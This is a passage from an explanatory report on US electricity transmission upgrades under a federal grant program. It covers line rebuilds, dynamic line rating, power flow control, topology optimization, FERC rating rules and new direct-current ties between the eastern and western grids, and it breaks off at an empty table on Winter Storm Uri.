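One of them is the 12.7-mile line from Montour to Saegers, which the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2025) allowed PPL to rebuild. Its 37 lattice towers date from the early 1970s and use weathering steel, which forms a layer of rust meant to protect the metal beneath. PPL expected them to last about 75 years, but rust built up in the joints, where it can bend steel and shear off bolts. A contractor inspected all 37 towers in 2024 and rated 78 percent as severe, meaning that more than half of a tower's joints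 had this rust.

PPL considered keeping some of the old structures and replacing the wires. It compared the cost of each option over 45 years:

| Option for the Montour–Saegers line | Estimated cost over 45 years |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the whole line | $180.8 million |
| Replace some structures and some of the wires | $181.6 million |
| Replace some structures and all of the wires | $230.3 million |
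| Restore the existing structures | $256.1 million |

PPL estimated that the rebuild would cost almost $50 million less than full reconductoring, probably because the remaining old structures would soon have needed work. But the rebuild's estimated cost was less than half a percent below that of the partial option. PPL based its estimates on preliminary engineering and average costs from similar projects, so that difference is too small to mean much. The condition of the towers was a better reason to choose the rebuild.

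For the new line, PPL chose 1,590 kcmil annealed aluminum on steel, the same type and size of wire it used to fix the overload on the line to New Jersey. The choice makes sense for a rebuild, because a carbon core is most valuable when it lets a utility keep towers that would otherwise be too short. PPL is putting up 108 new steel poles anyway. They will be about 95 to 180 feet tall, compared with 80 to 175 feet for the old structures, which gives a cheaper wire more room to sag.

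PPL estimated the construction cost at about $65 million, or $5.1 million per mile, close to the minimum for the SPARK project. PPL planned to start in August 2025 and finish in February 2027. According to the commission's order, PPL would pay for the work. The commission issued that order more than seven months before the department invited SPARK applications, so PPL planned at least one rebuild near Montour with no prospect of this grant.

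Another PPL rebuild runs 9.25 miles from Montour into Columbia County. PPL Electric's *Montour Columbia 230 kV Transmission Line Rebuild Project* (2025) gives corrosion as the reason for the rebuild and schedules construction from spring 2027 to spring 2028. Those dates would fit within the SPARK program, but the line is less than a third as long as the one in the grant.

A rebuild can also add capacity by adding a second circuit, or complete set of wires. In an older project, PPL replaced the single-circuit towers on a 16-mile line south of Harrisburg with taller poles that carry two circuits. The work doubled the line's capacity, took about a year and cost $44 million, according to T&D World's *PPL Electric Utilities completes Brunner Island West Shore power line rebuild*. That is about $2.8 million per mile, although prices have risen since. A second circuit also helps with the single-failure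 rule, because one circuit can stay in service if the other fails.

### Why existing corridors are faster

On May 15, 2025, PPL applied to rebuild the Montour–Saegers line, and the commission approved the application on July 24. Nobody protested, and the commission held no hearings. Pennsylvania has a shorter approval process for lines that a utility rewires or rebuilds without substantially changing the right-of-way. PPL kept the same number of structures on each property and put none on properties that had none before.

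By contrast, PPL wants to build a new line to a proposed data center in Union County, just to the west. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *PPL shifts power line route, but farmers remain concerned* (2026) reports that PPL presented route options earlier in the year and then moved the route, but farmers still had concerns when the company held an open house in October. A new line needs land from people who get nothing from it except, perhaps, a payment. Rewiring an old line mostly avoids disputes over land, which may save more time than any difference in construction.

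### Where new wires disappoint

A line's lowest-rated part sets its limit. Current also has to pass through the circuit breakers, switches and measuring devices in the substations at each end, and many older ones can't carry as much as a modern wire. If a 230 kV line has new wires that can carry 1,700 amperes but a switch rated for 1,200, it can carry 478 MVA instead of 677. A replacement switch costs far less than 30 miles of wire, but large transformers are expensive and can take years to arrive.

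Replacing wires can also strain the grid, because crews usually have to take the line out of service. Neighboring lines then have to carry its load and still have enough spare capacity to handle another failure. Utilities therefore schedule the work for mild months or spread it over several seasons. On the Montour–Columbia line, PPL will avoid most of the outage by building the new line 150 feet to the side of the old one, which will stay in service until the new one is ready. The right-of-way there is 350 feet wide, which leaves room for both lines. The Montour–Saegers right-of-way is mostly 100 to 150 feet wide. In Texas, American Electric Power's crews replaced the wires while the lines were live, which requires specialized equipment and training.

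New wires can waste less energy than old ones or more, depending on how much current they carry. A 30-mile line with Drake wires loses about 10 MW as heat, or 2.8 percent of the power sent, when each wire carries its limit of 900 amperes. Carbon-core wires of the same thickness would lose about 7.6 MW at that current, because they contain more aluminum and stay cooler. At 1,700 amperes, however, they would lose about 36 MW, or 5.4 percent of the power sent. Power plants have to generate extra power to cover the losses, and customers pay for the fuel.

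The reactance causes a similar problem for voltage. The magnetic fields along those 30 miles take up reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains the fields and does no useful work. They take up about 58 megavolt-amperes at 900 amperes and about 208 at 1,700 amperes. Voltage can sag even on a line this short unless the utility installs equipment such as capacitors to supply the reactive power.

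These costs matter less if the line runs near its new limit for only a few dozen hours a year, during heat waves or after another line has failed. They matter much more if a large customer uses the added capacity day and night. In that case, a utility may do better to build a second circuit, which splits the current and cuts the losses on each set of wires to about a quarter.

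## How sensors and controls free capacity

Sensors and controls help operators use capacity on existing wires that would otherwise go unused. Dynamic line rating (DLR) recalculates a line's limit based on local weather. Power flow control devices shift electricity from full lines to emptier ones. Topology optimization software finds circuit breakers that operators can open or close to relieve a full line.

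The Department of Energy has reported only a combined total of nearly 21,000 miles for these technologies, with no breakdown by type. According to Levy and Daly, the department said the projects would use sensors that measure weather in real time, or would direct power away from congested paths. The sensors are for dynamic line rating (DLR), but directing power could involve flow control devices, topology software or both. The funding rules also favored DLR, which Holland & Knight (2026) gave as an example of what the Grid Resilience money could pay for. DLR is also the main technology in a $13.7 million award to the utility Entergy.

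### Three ways to set a limit

A static rating assumes fixed, unfavorable weather. The utility picks an air temperature, wind speed and level of sunshine, calculates the line's limit once, and uses it for months. Planners at PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, used two sets of assumptions a year, according to the presentation *Dynamic Line Rating* (Quier and Alexander, 2021).

An ambient-adjusted rating replaces the assumed air temperature with the actual or forecast one, usually every hour. It may also leave out the sun's heat at night, but it still assumes a fixed wind. A dynamic rating also uses the actual wind, and often cloud cover or measurements from the wire itself.

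The heat balance from the previous section shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose a 230 kV line has Drake wires, the common steel-cored type, with a maximum temperature of 75°C. Its owner sets the static rating for full sun, air at 40°C and a wind of 2 feet per second blowing across the line. That gives about 730 amperes, or 291 MVA. On three sunny afternoons, the ratings would be:

| Afternoon | Air temperature | Wind across the line | Static rating | Ambient-adjusted rating | Dynamic rating |
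|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and calm | 35°C | 1 foot per second | 291 MVA | 317 MVA | 266 MVA |
| Hot and windy | 35°C | 10 feet per second | 291 MVA | 317 MVA | 498 MVA |
| Cool and windy | 10°C | 10 feet per second | 291 MVA | 418 MVA | 647 MVA |

A light breeze of 10 feet per second, about 7 miles per hour, raises the line's true limit on a hot afternoon by 88 percent compared with nearly still air. If the air is also 25°C cooler, the limit rises another 30 percent.

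Wind direction also affects the rating, because air flowing along a wire removes only about 40 percent as much heat as air flowing across it. If the wind on the hot and windy afternoon shifted to blow along the line, the rating would fall from 498 MVA to about 311 MVA, slightly less than the ambient-adjusted rating.

On the hot, calm afternoon, the dynamic rating is the lowest of the three. The ambient-adjusted rating overstates what the line can safely carry by about 51 MVA because it assumes twice the actual wind speed. DLR can therefore lower a line's rated capacity as well as raise it. The lower rating makes the line safer, but it applies on hot, still afternoons, when air conditioners use the most power.

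### Measuring the weather along a line

Some sensors clamp onto the wire and measure its temperature, current, tilt or vibration. Many draw their power from the magnetic field around the wire. Ameren, a utility in Illinois and Missouri, has put DLR devices from the Norwegian company Heimdall Power on congested lines, as a photograph with Howland's report on the grants shows. Other sensors sit on the towers and use lasers to track how low the wires hang. PPL calculates wind speed, air temperature and wire temperature from its sensors' data, according to T&D World's *PPL Electric Utilities Launches Line Rating Technology To Improve Reliability*.

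A clamp-on sensor can measure the wire's temperature and leave the wind to be calculated. Software combines that temperature with the current, air temperature and sunshine in the heat balance to calculate how much heat the wind is removing. It then uses the same balance to find the line's limit, which is the current that would heat the wire to its maximum temperature. This works poorly on a lightly loaded line because the current barely warms the wire, so a small error in the measured temperature becomes a large error in the estimated wind. A Drake wire produces only about 3 watts of heat per meter at 200 amperes, compared with 71 watts at 906 amperes.

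Energy Secretary Chris Wright described a different method when he announced the grants. He said optical fibers already in transmission lines could reveal the temperature and wind outside. Many lines have a ground wire above the power wires to catch lightning, and utilities often run fibers inside it for communications. An instrument in a substation can send laser pulses down a fiber and measure the faint light that scatters back. Heat and vibration change that light, and the time it takes to return shows where along the line the change occurred. A single instrument can cover many miles without crews climbing the towers.

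The ground wire doesn't normally carry the line's current, so its fiber can show the conditions near the power wires, but software has to calculate how hot those wires are.

A utility can also estimate ratings without equipment on the line, using software that combines weather station readings with a model of how air moves over hills, valleys and trees. Energy Central's *Smart Transmission Tools Modernize America's Power Grid*, which summarizes an Energy Department article, credits Idaho National Laboratory's GLASS software with pioneering the use of real-time weather in ratings. A weather model can cover thousands of miles cheaply, but it can miss a sheltered spot that a sensor would detect.

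Sheltered spots matter because the weakest span, or stretch between two towers, limits the whole line. With towers 300 meters apart, a 30-mile line has about 160 spans. If 159 of them are in a breeze and one is in still air behind a ridge, that one sets the line's rating. Engineers have to put sensors where the wind is likely to be weakest, or subtract a safety margin for the spans they don't measure.

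### From the wire to the control room

In a presentation to PJM, its regional grid operator, PPL Electric Utilities (2020) described how it turns sensor data into operating limits, or ratings, for its lines. Software first calculates a current rating from the data, then adds weather forecasts to predict ratings for later hours. The ratings then go to the system that operators use to run the lines. A machine-learning program uses the results to improve later calculations.

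Forecast ratings may matter more than real-time ones. Grid operators decide a day ahead which power plants to start, because many plants take hours to warm up. Unexpected capacity at 3 p.m. can still let operators use more of the cheap plants already running, but it comes too late to change the day's plan. Since October 2022, PPL has sent PJM hourly forecasts of the next day's ratings, according to *PPL Electric Utilities' first-of-its-kind innovation improves reliability, reduces costs*, a copy of a PPL announcement on Jotup. In the announcement, PPL describes itself as the first American utility to use DLR in both real-time and market operations.

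A small error in the weather forecast can cause a large error in the forecast of a line's capacity. Suppose forecasters predict a wind of 10 feet per second for the hot and windy afternoon, but it blows at only 5. The line's limit will be about 405 MVA instead of 498. If operators planned to use all of the forecast capacity, they will have to find about 93 MW elsewhere, probably by running more expensive plants closer to the customers. They will have some time to respond because the wires take several minutes to heat up.

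Utilities can reduce this risk by using a cautious forecast, such as a rating that the line's actual capacity should exceed in 95 of every 100 hours. The more cautious the forecast, the less of the extra capacity revealed by the sensors they can use. PPL's operators can also compare the live rating with a table of ambient-adjusted ratings, which serves as a backup, according to *Success stories* by Ampacimon, a Belgian company that makes DLR sensors.

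### What PPL got from its sensors

PPL's first DLR project covered three 230 kV lines in Pennsylvania that were often congested. On one of them, between the Harwood and Susquehanna substations, Quier and Alexander compared sensors with two ways of adding physical capacity:

| | New wires | Second circuit | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete | 2–3 years | 3–5 years | Months |
| Cost | $0.5 million per mile | $2–3 million per mile | Under $1 million in total |
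| Estimated added capacity | 34% | 106% | 10–30% |
| Time out of service | Extended | Extended | None |

The line already had annealed aluminum wires, the heat-tolerant type described in the last section. That may explain why new wires would have added only 34 percent. The presentation projected $14.5 million in congestion costs on this line in 2025. If sensors costing $1 million cut those costs by only a tenth, they would pay for themselves in under a year.

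PPL's expectations fell as the project went on. In October 2020, PPL Electric Utilities (2020) told PJM that DLR could raise ratings by up to 100 percent, depending on conditions. A month later, it used past temperatures and wind speeds to estimate an average gain of almost 30 percent, and it expected sensor data to show a larger one. In December 2022, PPL (2022) presented a simulation of one of the lines over most of a year, in which DLR averaged only 5 percent more than the ambient-adjusted emergency rating.

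All three figures could be right. In the example above, the rating on a cool, windy afternoon was more than double the static rating, but few hours are that favorable. The 5 percent gain is also measured against ambient-adjusted ratings, which already include the benefit of cooler air. A utility that moves straight from static ratings to DLR will report a larger gain than one that already adjusts for temperature, even if both end up with the same limit.

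The capacity gains reported from operation are also modest. Ampacimon, a vendor, puts PPL's gain at up to 16 percent. The average is probably lower, since vendors have reason to publish their best number.

PPL's savings look better than its capacity figures. Daily Energy Insider reported at the launch that PPL expected the three lines to save customers about $23 million a year in congestion costs. Energy Central says dynamic line ratings cut congestion costs by $64 million and let PPL avoid a $12 million rebuild. A small increase in capacity can save a lot of money because congestion costs build up in the hours when a line is full. If a line is 3 percent short of what the market needs in a given hour, a 5 percent higher rating ends the congestion for that hour.

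The $64 million is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers or how PPL separated the sensors' effect from other changes. Congestion costs rise and fall with fuel prices, so savings measured by comparing one year with another could come from cheaper gas rather than DLR.

Ampacimon puts the cost of the rebuild at $50 million, four times Energy Central's figure. The two figures may refer to different options. At the costs in the table, about 20 miles of new wires would cost $10 million, while a second circuit over the same distance would cost $40 million to $60 million.

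PPL Electric Utilities (2021) said it was also considering whether a long record of dynamic ratings could justify better static ones. If a line's records show that the wind almost never drops below 3 feet per second, the utility could justify raising the wind speed it had assumed, which was 2 feet per second. The change would cost almost nothing and wouldn't depend on a forecast.

Results elsewhere vary. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh utility, found an average of 25 percent more capacity on lines with sensors, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Duquesne Light Company enhances grid capacity, reliability with dynamic line rating system*. The company called the data preliminary and hadn't yet begun using it to run the lines. Energy Central reports capacity gains of up to 14 percent for Oncor, which runs power lines in Texas, and a general range of 10 to 40 percent. These figures suggest that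 dynamic line rating usually reveals useful capacity, but they use different baselines and mix averages with maximums, so they don't show which utility or sensor did best.

### Entergy's award

Entergy supplies electricity in four southern states. On September 30, 2026, it announced that the department had selected it for a $13.7 million grant to improve power delivery in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi, according to WBRZ's *Entergy gets $13.7M federal grant to boost grid capacity* (2026).

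*Entergy's $13.7M DOE Grant for Grid-Enhancing Tech* (Kowalski, 2026), a commentary skeptical of how utilities earn their profits, describes a four-year project to install DLR sensors on 1,125 miles of line and upgrade substations. Entergy is aiming for at least 25 percent more transfer capacity on selected corridors and has modeled gains of 29 to 61 percent, depending on the segment. These details are less certain than the size of the award because they come from the commentary alone.

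The 25 percent target matches the minimum increase that the department sought from software and other operational changes. Entergy's modeled gains are far higher than any reported from PPL's operating lines. Entergy may be comparing DLR with static ratings set for a Gulf Coast summer, which would leave room for large gains in every other season. Its lines may also cross flat, open country with steadier wind. The project's results will be more informative if Entergy reports the capacity gained over ambient-adjusted ratings, especially when the lines are congested.

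Entergy's project is very cheap per mile. Entergy is too large for the small-utility discount and has to pay at least half the cost, so the total should be at least $27.4 million, or about $24,000 per mile. The Tennessee Valley Authority's SPARK project, which includes new wires, would cost about fifty times as much per mile.

Entergy's lines would make up about 5 percent of the program's 21,000 miles but receive 0.7 percent of its federal money. If all 21,000 miles cost the government the same per mile, the total would be about $256 million, or 13 percent of the $1.9 billion. Other projects may use more expensive equipment, but most of the federal money is probably going to physical construction.

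Entergy was interested in the technology before it won the grant. In March, Electric Energy Online (2026) carried a company article describing real-time monitoring of lines in Louisiana. According to the article, utilities around the world had used such monitoring to increase line capacity by as much as 40 percent.

### Steering power onto emptier lines

Raising a line's rating helps little if a neighboring line reaches its limit first. Electricity flows along every available path, and operators normally can't control how it divides. The split depends on each path's impedance (its total opposition to alternating current), which on a transmission line is mostly reactance.

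If two lines connect the same two substations, they have the same voltages and the same angle between their ends. By the power flow formula in the last section, the line with less reactance therefore carries more:

P₁ ÷ P₂ = X₂ ÷ X₁

P₁ and P₂ are the flows on the two lines, and X₁ and X₂ are their reactances.

Suppose two lines run from a group of power plants to a city. One is 30 miles long with 24 ohms of reactance, and the other is 60 miles long with 48 ohms. Each can carry up to 360 MW. The short line has half the reactance, so it carries two-thirds of the power. When the total reaches 540 MW, the short line is full, while the long one carries 180 MW, half its capacity.

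A power flow control device on the short line can raise the line's effective reactance by 12 ohms, to 36 ohms, which reduces its share of the power from two-thirds to four-sevenths. The two lines can then carry a total of 630 MW, with 360 MW on the short line and 270 MW on the long one. Adding 24 ohms instead would split the flow evenly, and both lines could reach their limits at a total of 720 MW.

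| Reactance added to the short line | Flow on the short line | Flow on the long line | Most the pair can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 MW | 180 MW | 540 MW |
| 12 ohms | 360 MW | 270 MW | 630 MW |
| 24 ohms | 360 MW | 360 MW | 720 MW |

Power electronics inside the device add a voltage in series with the line, timed a quarter of a cycle ahead of or behind the current, so the device doesn't resist the current the way a heating element does. To imitate 12 ohms at 900 amperes, it must produce about 10,800 volts in each of the line's three sets of wires. Reversing the timing makes the line behave like a shorter one and draws power toward it. Utilities have long done a similar job with phase-shifting transformers, which change the angle between the two ends of a path but are larger and usually adjust in mechanical steps.

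This example leaves out the single-failure rule, which would limit a pair of lines like this to 360 MW regardless of the device. Flow control is more useful in a dense network, where several lines would share the power from a failed line but one would overload long before the others.

Flow control also has drawbacks. Power on a longer path can lose more energy as heat, and added reactance lowers the voltage. A utility can also cause problems for neighboring utilities by pushing power onto their lines, so regional operators need to coordinate the settings. If every parallel line is already full, the device cannot redirect the power.

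In February 2026, outside SPARK, the Department of Energy selected a Johns Hopkins University project that will examine how flow control, DLR and better wires could make fuller use of existing corridors in PJM's territory.

### Relieving a line by opening another

Operators can also gain capacity by redirecting power with the circuit breakers they already have, which sometimes means taking a healthy line out of service.

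Suppose three lines of equal length form a triangle between a group of power plants, a town and a city. The direct line from the plants to the city can carry 500 MW, but the line from the town to the city can carry only 100 MW. The route through the town is twice as long as the direct line and has twice the reactance, so it takes a third of the flow. If the town's power use is negligible, the line from the town to the city reaches its limit when the plants send a total of 300 MW. The direct line then carries 200 MW, and its other 300 MW of capacity goes unused.

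If operators open the breakers on the weak line, all the power takes the direct route and the city can receive 500 MW. The town still gets electricity from the plants. But the city loses a backup path, so operators can do this only if other lines could supply the city after a failure.

In a real network, the best switch to open is rarely obvious. Even 20 breakers have more than a million possible combinations of open and closed, and a regional grid has thousands of breakers. Topology optimization software starts with a model of the grid's current flows and a list of overloaded or nearly overloaded lines. It estimates how much each possible switching action would change the flow on those lines and discards the actions that would have little effect. It runs full simulations of the best candidates to check that voltages stay within limits and that the grid could still survive any single failure.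 An operator reviews the results and decides whether to switch anything.

The technique needs little or no new hardware. By August 2026, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, whose territory includes much of the Midwest, had saved nearly $100 million that year with a similar approach, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC approves SPP ‘topology optimization’ plan for cutting grid congestion*. On August 19, federal regulators approved a plan for the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid on the central plains. Howland notes that the plan could reduce how often the operator makes wind farms cut their output.

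A switching action that helps in the morning may hurt by evening, when demand and the output of wind and solar farms have changed. Each operation also adds wear to a breaker. A model that omits an outage or has a wrong rating can recommend a harmful switch.

### When sensors find no usable capacity

DLR raises only the limit that heat imposes, so it does little for long lines, where voltage or stability usually sets the limit. The 21,000 miles may include many long lines.

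Substation equipment can also cancel the gain, as it can with new wires. A utility sometimes has to replace a switch before it can use the extra capacity its sensors reveal, which may be why Entergy's project includes substation work. Engineers also need to check the relays that automatically disconnect a line when they detect a dangerous current, because a relay set for the old limit could shut the line down when operators start using the new one.

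A large data center runs day and night, so it needs capacity even on windless afternoons. DLR can reduce the number of hours when a line is short of capacity, but it can't guarantee a constant supply as a thicker wire can. It helps most with loads that can cut back when the wind drops and with power sources that produce most in strong wind.

Connecting sensors to the control room creates another weakness. If an attacker or a faulty sensor overstated the wind, operators could unknowingly overload a line. If the wind were understated, they would run more expensive power plants than necessary. Utilities can guard against this by encrypting the data, comparing readings with nearby sensors and weather forecasts, and capping how far the rating may rise. If readings stop or look implausible, the system should automatically return to a safer rating, which matters most on hot, still afternoons, when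 the air cools lines least.

### What federal rules require

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission. In December 2021, it issued Order 881, which requires ambient-adjusted ratings on most of the lines under its authority. Every hour, utilities must use current temperature forecasts to update the ratings for the next ten days. They must use temperature steps of no more than 5°F and leave out the sun's heat at night. For Drake wires in 25°C air with a wind of 2 feet per second, leaving it out raises the limit from 906 to about 992 amperes, a gain of 9 percent.

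Utilities may use seasonal ratings for service more than ten days ahead. The order doesn't require dynamic ratings, but regional operators must have systems that can accept them at least hourly from utilities that use them. PPL linked its launch of dynamic line ratings to a FERC order, according to Pennsylvania Business Report's *PPL Electric Utilities activates dynamic line rating*.

FERC set July 12, 2025, as the deadline for complying with Order 881, though it has given several regional operators more time. As the order takes effect, DLR adds less capacity, because adjusting ratings for air temperature would have provided some of the gain without sensors. A fair estimate of the capacity SPARK adds should therefore start from the ambient-adjusted rating.

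In June 2024, FERC asked for comments on further requirements that ratings on all lines reflect the position of the sun and forecast cloud cover, and that ratings on windy, congested lines also reflect forecast wind. The request was an advance notice, which binds no one. FERC would have to publish a formal proposal and take more comments before adopting a rule, and it does not appear to have published one. A separate 2024 rule, Order 1920, requires utilities to consider DLR, power flow control and switching in long-term regional grid planning, but lets them choose other options.

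By July 2026, FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, had indicated at a Senate hearing that the agency was considering incentives for grid-enhancing technologies (Howland, 2026, *FERC eyes ‘grid-enhancing technology’ incentives*). An incentive would reward utilities that install the equipment, but those that don't want it could still make only the hourly temperature adjustments in Order 881.

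## New links between regional grids

Two of SPARK's largest awards would help move power between the eastern and western grids, which barely connect. According to Wilson (2026), in *Colorado to Receive $250 Million to Improve Transmission Links*, state agencies in Colorado and Oklahoma would each get $250 million, more than any other state. In Colorado, the utility Xcel Energy would replace an aging connection between the two grids with a larger one nearby. In Oklahoma, the award would help the developer Grid United build a new line of about 290 miles, rather than get more from existing lines.

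### Why the two grids run separately

The mainland United States has three main grids. One runs from the Atlantic to the Great Plains, another from there to the Pacific, and the third covers most of Texas. Within each grid, all the generators run in sync. Indiana's SPARK project connects the territories of two grid operators, but both are in the eastern grid, so ordinary lines can link them.

Operators aim to keep all three grids at 60 cycles a second, but each drifts slightly as demand and generation change. If one grid runs at 60.00 cycles a second and another at 60.01, the angle between them grows by 3.6 degrees every second, so grids that start exactly in step are exactly opposed after 50 seconds. Connecting them with an ordinary line at the wrong moment would cause a damaging surge of current.

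Operators can wait until the grids match before closing the switch, and the two will then bring each other into sync. Utilities joined the eastern and western grids this way in 1967, using a few alternating-current lines. The lines kept disconnecting because they were too weak to hold two such large systems together, and the utilities gave up in 1975.

The lines were too weak because when a power plant fails, generators across a synchronized grid all respond roughly in proportion to their size. The eastern grid has nearly three times the generating capacity of the western one. If the West lost a 1,000 MW plant, more than 700 MW of the replacement power would flow in from the East, over lines that could carry only a few hundred. Many strong lines would solve this, but they would have to cross long stretches of thinly populated country.

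Utilities have since connected the two grids through direct-current equipment. In *A big widening of this narrow electronic highway*, Best (2026) counts seven of these connections, or ties, including one in Canada. The US ties can carry about 1,320 MW in total, less than 1 percent of the western grid's peak demand.

### How a converter station works

Direct current flows steadily in one direction, so it has no cycle to keep in step. A converter station can therefore take power from one grid as alternating current, turn it into direct current, and build new alternating current that matches the other grid. At a back-to-back station, both conversions happen on one site:

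1. A transformer changes the incoming line's voltage to one that suits the converter.
2. Electronic switches connect the line's three sets of wires to the direct-current circuit in turn. They switch at least six times per cycle, which keeps the current flowing in one direction.
3. A large coil smooths out the remaining ripples.
4. A second group of switches feeds the direct current into three outgoing sets of wires, timed to the other grid's cycle.
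5. Another transformer adjusts the voltage for the outgoing line, and filters remove the unwanted frequencies that the switching creates.

In the older design, which is still common, the switches are thyristors. The station's controls can turn a thyristor on but not off, and they adjust the voltage by delaying the moment when it turns on:

Vdc = 1.35 × Vac × cos α

Vdc is the direct voltage, Vac is the alternating voltage at the converter, and α is the delay, measured as an angle within the 360-degree cycle. The formula leaves out small voltage drops inside the equipment. With 46 kV of alternating voltage and a delay of 15 degrees, the direct voltage is about 60 kV. At that voltage, a current of 3,500 amperes carries 210 MW, the capacity of Colorado's existing tie.

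A delay of 60 degrees would cut the voltage to about 31 kV. Beyond 90 degrees, the voltage becomes negative. Thyristors let current through in only one direction, so a negative voltage means power is leaving the direct-current circuit and entering the grid on that side. Operators can reverse the flow of power by swapping the delays on the two sides.

Operators decide how much power crosses the tie, whatever the phase angle between the grids. If a plant fails on one side, the tie doesn't automatically draw hundreds of extra megawatts from the other. The two conversions together waste about 2 percent of the power. Many newer stations use transistors, which the controls can turn off as well as on. These stations can help hold the local voltage steady and restart a grid after a blackout.

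For a long link, engineers put a converter station at each end and run direct current along the line between them. Reactance hardly affects a steady current, so the line avoids the stability limit that restricts long alternating-current lines. But converter stations are expensive, so direct current usually makes sense only over long distances or between grids that aren't synchronized.

### Colorado's larger tie

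The existing tie, near Lamar in southeastern Colorado, has been running since 2005. A line from there crosses into Kansas and connects with others that lead to the Texas Panhandle. Xcel serves customers in both Colorado and the Panhandle. The Panhandle around Amarillo belongs to the eastern grid, so the tie doesn't reach the separate Texas grid that supplies Dallas and Houston, although officials describe the project as a connection between Colorado and Texas.

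The award would go to the Colorado Energy Office, with Xcel as its partner, according to BizWest's *Colorado picked for $250M to strengthen electric grid* (2026). Xcel plans to move the connection to the May Valley substation, north of Lamar, and raise its capacity from 210 MW to 700 MW. Wilson says the connection could one day carry 2,000 MW.

May Valley is a better site because it is on the Power Pathway, a set of new 345 kV lines that Xcel has been building across eastern Colorado. The section that runs south to May Valley was due to be finished in 2025, according to an older report in the Longmont Leader. A 230 kV line with ordinary Drake wires can carry only about half the power a 700 MW tie could deliver. A 345 kV line carries 50 percent more at the same current, and it usually has two wires in place of each one, which raises its capacity to about 1,075 MVA.

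Before it won the grant, Xcel already had reasons to replace the tie. In its 2026 ten-year plan, Xcel's Colorado subsidiary wrote that several of the tie's subsystems had reached or passed the end of their expected lives (Public Service Company of Colorado's *Appendix F*). The subsidiary was also considering a larger replacement, but it classed the project as "Conceptual" and listed the capacity, cost and dates as to be determined.

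By September, the project had a price of $1.2 billion. Jaffe (2026), in *Cash from feds will spark $1.2B electric transmission project in eastern Colorado*, describes it as 28 miles long and says customers will pay most of the cost. At the price of PPL's rebuild near Montour, about $5 million per mile, 28 miles of line would cost only $140 million, so most of the money is probably for converters and other substation equipment.

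The project would add 490 MW at about $2,450 per kilowatt, while the Tennessee Valley Authority expects to pay $84 per kilowatt for its SPARK upgrade. The comparison is a little unfair to Xcel because its project also has to replace its existing 210 MW. Spread over all 700 MW, the cost is about $1,710 per kilowatt. Some of the new equipment may also be large enough for later expansion.

Xcel can probably keep using the line into Kansas, but more than tripling the capacity of the existing tie requires new converters. Xcel would put them at a different substation, probably with some new line to reach it. Wilson is therefore only partly right in writing that the project involves modernizing existing equipment and lines, in keeping with a March executive order that favors existing rights-of-way over new construction.

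### Oklahoma's new line

The Three Corners Connector would be an entirely new direct-current line of up to 525 kV, running from Pueblo, Colorado, to Guymon in the Oklahoma Panhandle. *Oklahoma to get millions in federal funding for planned electricity transmission project* (Bennett-Steele, 2026) reports that the $250 million is for this line. The developer, Grid United, belongs to Centaurus Capital, the Houston family office of John and Laura Arnold. The line could carry power in either direction and from any kind of plant, according to OK Energy Today's *$2.1B Transmission line to stretch across Oklahoma Panhandle* (2026).

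The project fits poorly with the department's preference for quick work on existing rights-of-way (HigherGov's *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (IIJA)* (2026)), but it meets the department's aim of moving more power between areas.

In February 2026, Otero County, Colorado, drew up a permit for Grid United covering the 47.7 miles of the route within the county, about a sixth of the total. The developer had already obtained options from landowners along that whole stretch, according to Otero County's *Permit Issued to Conduct a Designated Activity of State Interest* (2026). An option gives the developer the right to buy an easement (permission to use the land) later. Before construction begins, Grid United must show the county that it has every easement and permit the entire project needs. It must also guarantee $3.6 million for replanting disturbed land.

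The route crosses three other Colorado counties and two in Oklahoma. By January 2026, Grid United had also asked the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, for permission to build its part of the line there.

The line's capacity is less certain than its route. SECO News' *About The Valley*, a local report on an early open house, gave 3,000 MW and a cost of $1.5 billion. The county permit puts the cost at about $2 billion and mentions a first phase but gives no capacity. A 525 kV link could carry 3,000 MW with a current of about 2,860 amperes, since its two conductors, at +525 kV and −525 kV, have 1,050 kV between them. But in November 2026 the department conditionally offered up to $2.8 billion in financing for Grid United's Wyoming Intertie, a 106-mile link of 1,800 MW (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers $2.8B Conditional Loan for 1.8-GW Wyoming Link*). If a shorter and smaller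 link needs that much, either $2 billion is a low estimate for Three Corners or it would pay for considerably less than 3,000 MW.

The permit also repeats an estimate that the line would save Colorado's electricity customers about $4 billion, without saying over how many years.

The federal grant probably supports only part of the line. SPARK recipients pledged $3.35 billion in total, including about $950 million from Xcel. The 29 projects outside Colorado and Oklahoma share about $1.4 billion in federal money, and most of those recipients must at least match what they get. That leaves little more than $1 billion in pledged money for Three Corners, but finishing a $2 billion line would take $1.75 billion on top of the grant. The department had selected the project only for negotiations, so the agreement could still cover a smaller or larger part of the line.

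### What a distant neighbor can offer

A better local line can deliver only the power that plants in the area have to spare. In a severe cold spell, those plants may already be running at full capacity, or their equipment may have frozen. A link to another grid gives access to plants in different weather and often in another time zone.

Colorado's clocks are an hour behind those in most of Kansas and Oklahoma, so if demand peaks at 6 p.m. local time on both sides of the boundary, it peaks an hour earlier on the plains. When demand on the plains reaches 10,000 MW, a western region of the same size might need only 9,500 MW, and an hour later the figures reverse. Each region needs 10,000 MW of plants if they aren't linked. A link would let each send the other 250 MW at its peak, so each could manage with 9,750 MW of plants, or 500 MW less in total.

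The regions can also share reserves, the plants that operators keep ready in case another fails. If the largest plant in each of two regions produces 1,000 MW, each region has to keep 1,000 MW in reserve. With 500 MW of spare capacity on a link between them, each could keep 500 MW and borrow the rest, cutting the total from 2,000 MW to 1,000 MW.

This works only if the two regions don't lose their largest plants at the same time. Operators also have to keep some of the link's capacity free for emergencies rather than use it all for everyday trade. A large link can fail too, so a region importing 700 MW over the new Colorado tie would need enough reserves to cover losing all 700 MW.

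### A test from February 2021

During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, extreme cold raised demand across the central United States while gas supplies failed and power plants froze. The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator on the eastern side of both proposed links, ordered utilities to cut off some customers. The cuts reached 610 MW on February 15 and 2,718 MW the next morning, and lasted about four hours in total.

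The table shows how far extra imports could have reduced those cuts, if the West had power to spare and the lines on both sides could carry it. The 1,000 MW case illustrates a smaller version of Three Corners.

| Additional link | Share of the February 15 cut | Share of the largest February 16 cut |
|---|---|---|
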